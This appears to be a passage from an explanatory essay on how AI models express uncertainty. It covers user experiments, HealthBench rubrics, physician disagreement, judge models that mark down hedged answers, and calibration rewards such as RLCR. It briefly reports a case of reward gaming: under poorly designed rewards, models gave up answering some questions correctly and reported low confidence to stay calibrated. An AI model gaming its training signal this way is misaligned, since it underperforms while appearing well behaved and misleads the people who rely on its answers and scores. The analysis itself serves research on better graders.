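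Experiments can also check whether something irrelevant affects a choice. Money that a person has already spent and can't recover, for example, shouldn't influence what they do next. *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) reports an online experiment that BIT, a behavioural research company, ran with 3,793 British and American adults. One form of help from a language model made people's choice of a meeting room depend less on money already spent. This method can detect a better way of deciding even if nobody knows which room was best, but it can't detect when a consistent decision is based on bad information. BIT also warns that people don't always do in real life what they say they would do in an online experiment.

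Economists can measure how efficiently people take investment risks without judging how much risk they should want. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), South Korean workers could revise imaginary pension portfolios after an AI had recommended either an aggressive or a conservative one. The advice changed how much risk they took but not how efficiently they took it. Workers who revised their portfolios typically made about half of the recommended change, and they also made changes unrelated to the advice.

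Studies that score only the advice don't account for people who follow it partway. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, takes prompts written by a representative sample of people and simulates how their finances would develop over a lifetime if they followed GPT-5.2's replies. The simulation lets researchers estimate decades of consequences without waiting for them. But it measures how much the advice would help someone who followed it fully, and the benefit to someone who follows only part of it may be very different.

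Researchers can use records of later behaviour to see what people did. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their actual trades. After investors started using the assistant, their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return they gave up through poor diversification, at the level of risk they had chosen, fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points among the less diversified. This lost return is close to a measure of regret, and it doesn't depend on which stocks happened to rise. But investors chose whether to use the assistant, so some of the improvement may come from people who had already decided to invest more carefully. Baldinger reduced this problem by comparing investors who adopted the assistant at different times, but only random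 assignment would remove it.

When the right choice depends on a person's own life, researchers have to check both whether people took the AI's advice and how things turned out for them. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being didn't improve.

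## How graders and training treat hedging

Experiments with people take months, but training a model requires scores for huge numbers of replies. Developers therefore use faster graders, such as a list of criteria, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that compares each reply with a known answer. If a grader gives higher scores to confident replies, or to cautious ones, training can make the model habitually reply that way.

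In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model writes several replies to a question and a grader scores each one. The training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Suppose the chance of frost tonight is 50%, and the model sometimes answers "It will freeze" and sometimes "There's about a 50% chance of frost". If the grader gives the first reply 0.8 and the second 0.7 because it marks down any sign of doubt, the model will learn to write the first kind. It may then sound just as certain about medicines or the law. If the developer uses this model to judge replies or write training examples, the next model can pick up the same habit.

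### Scoring replies with HealthBench

HealthBench is a test of health advice that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which the physicians wrote separately for each conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, explains the scoring. Each criterion has positive points if a reply should meet it and negative points if it shouldn't. A language model judges whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is

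points earned / total positive points available

In the guide's example, a woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. The table shows the scores for the guide's sample reply and for an imaginary reply that invents a clinical detail and doesn't tell her to ask her doctor about the dose.

| Criterion | Points | Sample reply | Imaginary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why people need insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
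| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 22/22 = 1 | 10/22 = 0.45 |

None of these criteria concerns uncertainty, but 1,071 of the conversations (21%) fall under the theme "responding under uncertainty", which covers ambiguous symptoms and changing medical knowledge. Another 594 test whether a model notices missing information and asks for it.

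Whether such a test rewards useful hedging depends on what its criteria give points for. Suppose a rubric for the gardener's question gives 6 points for a chance of frost close to 50%, 4 for acknowledging doubt, and −5 for presenting either outcome as certain. If the score is the points earned divided by the 10 available, "There's about a 50% chance of frost" scores 1, "Frost is possible, but forecasts are uncertain" scores 0.4, and "It will freeze" scores −0.5. If the rubric left out the first criterion, only 4 points would be available and the vague reply would also score 1, so training on these scores would not favor the useful one.

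Even the full rubric's scores can conflict with decision value. Being told "It will freeze" leads the gardener to buy covers, which saves her $30 on average that night, while the vague reply doesn't change her decision. The rubric's penalty for false certainty makes sense only because the same answer would harm other people, such as her neighbour with the cheap lettuce.

Rubrics can also favour long replies. Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, more than any other quality, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. In the original study, replies that physicians wrote without AI scored 0.13, while the best models of April 2025 scored 0.49. Part of that gap may be because the physicians wrote less, not because their advice was worse. An evaluator could correct for this by comparing replies of similar length or subtracting points for extra words. Without a correction,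 a model can add many caveats and lose points only if a criterion penalises them.

### OpenAI's health results

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, marking among other things where a reply sounded too confident or missed important context. Researchers turn this feedback into rubrics. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it uses those rubrics directly as training rewards, but it credits the physicians with shaping how ChatGPT responds.

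OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 replies from physicians and models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those from physicians and older models. GPT-5.5 Instant also failed less often to ask for context it needed. The text of the announcement gives no separate result for how well the replies expressed uncertainty and mentions no adjustment for length.

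The panel rated how helpful each reply would be for a health decision, but no patient had to make such a decision. The ratings may not reflect how much the replies would help patients, because in Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using the models did much worse than the models did alone.

OpenAI also reports that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Better knowledge could explain the fall, but so could fewer or vaguer claims.

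User feedback can push models in the opposite direction from physicians' criteria. In its notes on a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reported fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. People usually give feedback before they see how a decision turned out, so they can report which caveats annoy them but not which would have prevented a mistake.

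### Where physicians disagree

A rubric measures good hedging consistently only if qualified people apply it the same way. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

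| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only (medicine has no clear answer) | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Reducible (missing context or ambiguous wording) | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed much more when information was missing, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. They seem able to agree on whether a reply handled an open medical question properly, which makes rubrics more promising for such questions than one might expect. When the patient has left something out, one physician may want the assistant to ask which other medicines the patient takes, while another may be content with general advice and a warning. A model's score then depends partly on which view the grader shares.

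The pattern was similar across types of criteria. Those about hedging divided physicians least (19.2%), and those about seeking context divided them most (30.0%).

This result has three limitations. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report adjusting the comparison for which criteria the physicians applied. The criterion alone explains 4–7% of the variation, so conversations with missing information may simply have had criteria that were harder to judge. And 94% of the cases had only two graders, with no physician grading the same case twice, so a split could reflect either two considered views or one physician who would have answered differently on another day.

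Agreement between graders also doesn't prove that a criterion measures the right thing. Two physicians can agree that a reply "acknowledges uncertainty" without knowing whether it would help a patient decide.

Disagreement between graders matters differently in training than in testing. Graders' random errors largely cancel out over thousands of replies, but errors from a judge model that always favors the same side don't. Suppose half of physicians would want the assistant to ask a question and half would want it to answer at once. If the judge always favors asking, training will push the model towards asking every time. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, but that overall rate doesn't rule out such a consistent bias.

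### Language models that mark down doubt

A judge may also react to the hedge itself. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models for this with the EMBER benchmark. The researchers took answers that people had marked right or wrong and added a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", or a phrase of confidence, without changing the facts. The models then judged each answer against a reference.

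Most of the models marked answers down for phrases of confidence or doubt, and more so for doubt. Llama 3 8B, a small model, accepted 95% of one set of correct answers in their original form, 90% with a phrase of confidence added, and only 48% with a phrase of doubt added. The larger Llama 3 70B dropped only from 95% to 92% when the answers sounded doubtful. In another test, adding doubt to a stronger model's answers made model judges switch more than 30% of their preferences to a weaker model's answers. Human judges showed no such bias.

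Training a model with a judge like Llama 3 8B would have penalized it for expressing doubt, even when its answer was right. All five judges, including GPT-4o, are now old, and the effect was smaller in larger models, so the figures are better evidence of a danger in automatic grading than of how current judges behave.

EMBER's ideal judge gives the same verdict whether or not an answer is hedged. That standard works for grading correctness but not for training a model to hedge well. The judge would give "1998" and "possibly 1998" the same score whether the year is right or wrong, so its scores can't teach the model when to express doubt. To teach that, a grader has to score hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones, and confident right answers above hedged right ones.

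### Rewarding confidence as well as correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a reward that does this with numbers. The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however sure the model sounds. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence, q, with its answer. It then subtracts a Brier score:

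reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the gardener asks when her variety of tomato first went on sale. The model's best guess, 1998, has a 60% chance of being right, and 1989 has a 30% chance. The table shows the average reward for four replies under three rules.

| Reply | Correctness only | Brier score only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
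| "1998, 100% sure" | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| "1998, 60% sure" | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| "1989, 30% sure" | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| A year that is certainly wrong, "0% sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward counts only correctness, the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. A model rewarded only on the Brier score can get the best score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. RLCR gives the highest average reward to the answer most likely to be right, stated with accurate confidence. When the stated confidence equals the answer's probability of being right, p, the average reward is p², which rises with p.

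Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty, so the point for being right may not make up for it. If it replaced the Brier score, "1998, 60% sure" would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The certainly wrong year would still earn 0, so the model would score higher by giving that year.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, including mathematics and general knowledge.

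| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: right | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with hardly any loss of accuracy. Training for correctness alone left the model worse calibrated on questions outside the training task than before training. This supports the worry that ordinary rewards encourage overconfidence that spreads to other tasks.

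Stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, after RLCR, a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one 69% of the time, counting ties as half. After training for correctness alone, the figure is 50%, no better than chance.

RLCR worked less well on questions unlike those used in training. Its calibration error there was 0.21, meaning that the stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average, which is enough to change many decisions. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated, but was less accurate on other subjects.

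### Do confidence rewards measure usefulness?

RLCR rewards calibration, but it also rewards confidence that distinguishes easier questions from harder ones. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first reports 60% confidence every time, and its average reward is 0.36. The second reports 90% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and is right at those rates. Its average reward is 0.45.

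Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, provide a way to connect such rewards with decisions. They start from the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues, under which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). They then add up the points for every target, t, below the model's stated confidence, c, and give each target a weight, w(t):

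reward if right = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

reward if wrong = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Each target can represent a reader who acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is above t. If w(t) = 2(1 − t), the two rewards are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², the same as RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers. A reader with threshold t then gains 2(1 − t) by acting on a right answer and loses 2t by acting on a wrong one.

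These readers have the same pattern of gains and losses as the crowd of gardeners whose covers cost anything from $0 to $100. A gardener with $100 worth of plants and covers that cost $30 gains $70 by covering the plants before a frost and loses $30 by covering them on a mild night. RLCR's reward therefore measures usefulness for a crowd whose thresholds are spread evenly, who all have the same total at stake, and who all take the stated confidence at face value. Few real groups of users are like that, so Schneider and colleagues' objection to the Brier score applies here too.

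A developer who knows more about the users can choose other weights. If w(t) is 1 for every target, high thresholds count for more and confident errors are penalized much more heavily. An answer with a stated confidence of 95% then scores 0.95 if right and -2.05 if wrong. Under RLCR, it scores almost 1 if right and -0.90 if wrong. The harsher reward would be better suited to a question about how far to dilute a concentrated spray than to one about when a tomato variety went on sale.

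The weights also determine how heavily the reward penalises overconfidence relative to underconfidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, RLCR subtracts 0.04 from the average reward whether the model reports 40% or 80% confidence. With equal weights, reporting 40% loses about 0.04 and reporting 80% loses about 0.08. Tan and colleagues arrange several rewards on a spectrum from those that favour overconfidence to those that favour underconfidence. In their experiments on reading and mathematics questions, models tended to err in the direction their reward favoured. A perfectly calibrated model would show no such difference, because the same confidence would earn the highest average reward under all the rewards that penalise miscalibration.

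They also found that the problem of the certainly wrong year can occur in real training. When rewards were badly designed, models sometimes gave up on answering some questions correctly and reported low confidence, which kept them well calibrated. Models were less prone to this when the rewards met Tan and colleagues' conditions.

Even a well-chosen reward misses part of what makes an answer useful. It gives no extra credit for telling readers something they didn't know. It also doesn't check how they interpret the stated confidence, although Band and colleagues' training did this with a simulated reader. If the grader accepts only direct answers, it marks both "I don't know" and a clarifying question such as "Is your garden in a hollow?" as wrong. Under RLCR, any guess with some chance of being right earns a higher reward than abstaining at 0% confidence, so the model learns to answer every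 question, leaving readers to ignore the doubtful answers.

These rewards also require a known answer, so for questions that research hasn't settled, a developer has to fall back on rubrics or judges.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and developers can use them to write criteria for graders. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its Model Spec.

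OpenAI has changed how its Model Spec presents the rules on uncertainty. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and context alone can override them. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI included expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine. It recommended clarifying questions for a different risk, misunderstanding what the user wants.

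The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't cover. Two of the values, honesty and supporting human agency, bear directly on hedging. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

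The value of human agency is close to decision value, but it also limits how far an assistant should steer people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, but not to treat its guess about what someone would eventually decide as their decision. An assistant could tell the gardener that there is a 50% chance of frost and that covers cost less than she would lose on average without them, then leave the choice to her.

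Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the new and old versions, considers them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in rules about hedging. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't invent a medicine's dose, but it is harder to decide whether a 5% chance of frost deserves a warning, and the answer depends on what the person has outside.

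In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution emphasizes character and virtue more than rules. It treats both deliberate vagueness and needless caution as faults. A grader could use one criterion for hiding a conclusion that the evidence supports and another for adding warnings irrelevant to the person asking.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect its new Model Spec and is exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

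Training a model to follow rules about hedging is difficult partly because a grader usually sees only the conversation. The test in OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb is whether a warning would change what the user does, and a grader who reads "There's a 30% chance of frost" can't apply it without knowing what the user has at stake. A developer could give the grader those facts, including the $100 worth of plants and the $20 covers, while the model sees only what a user would normally write. The grader could then check whether the same reply would lead this gardener to cover her plants and a neighbour with cheaper plants to leave theirs uncovered.
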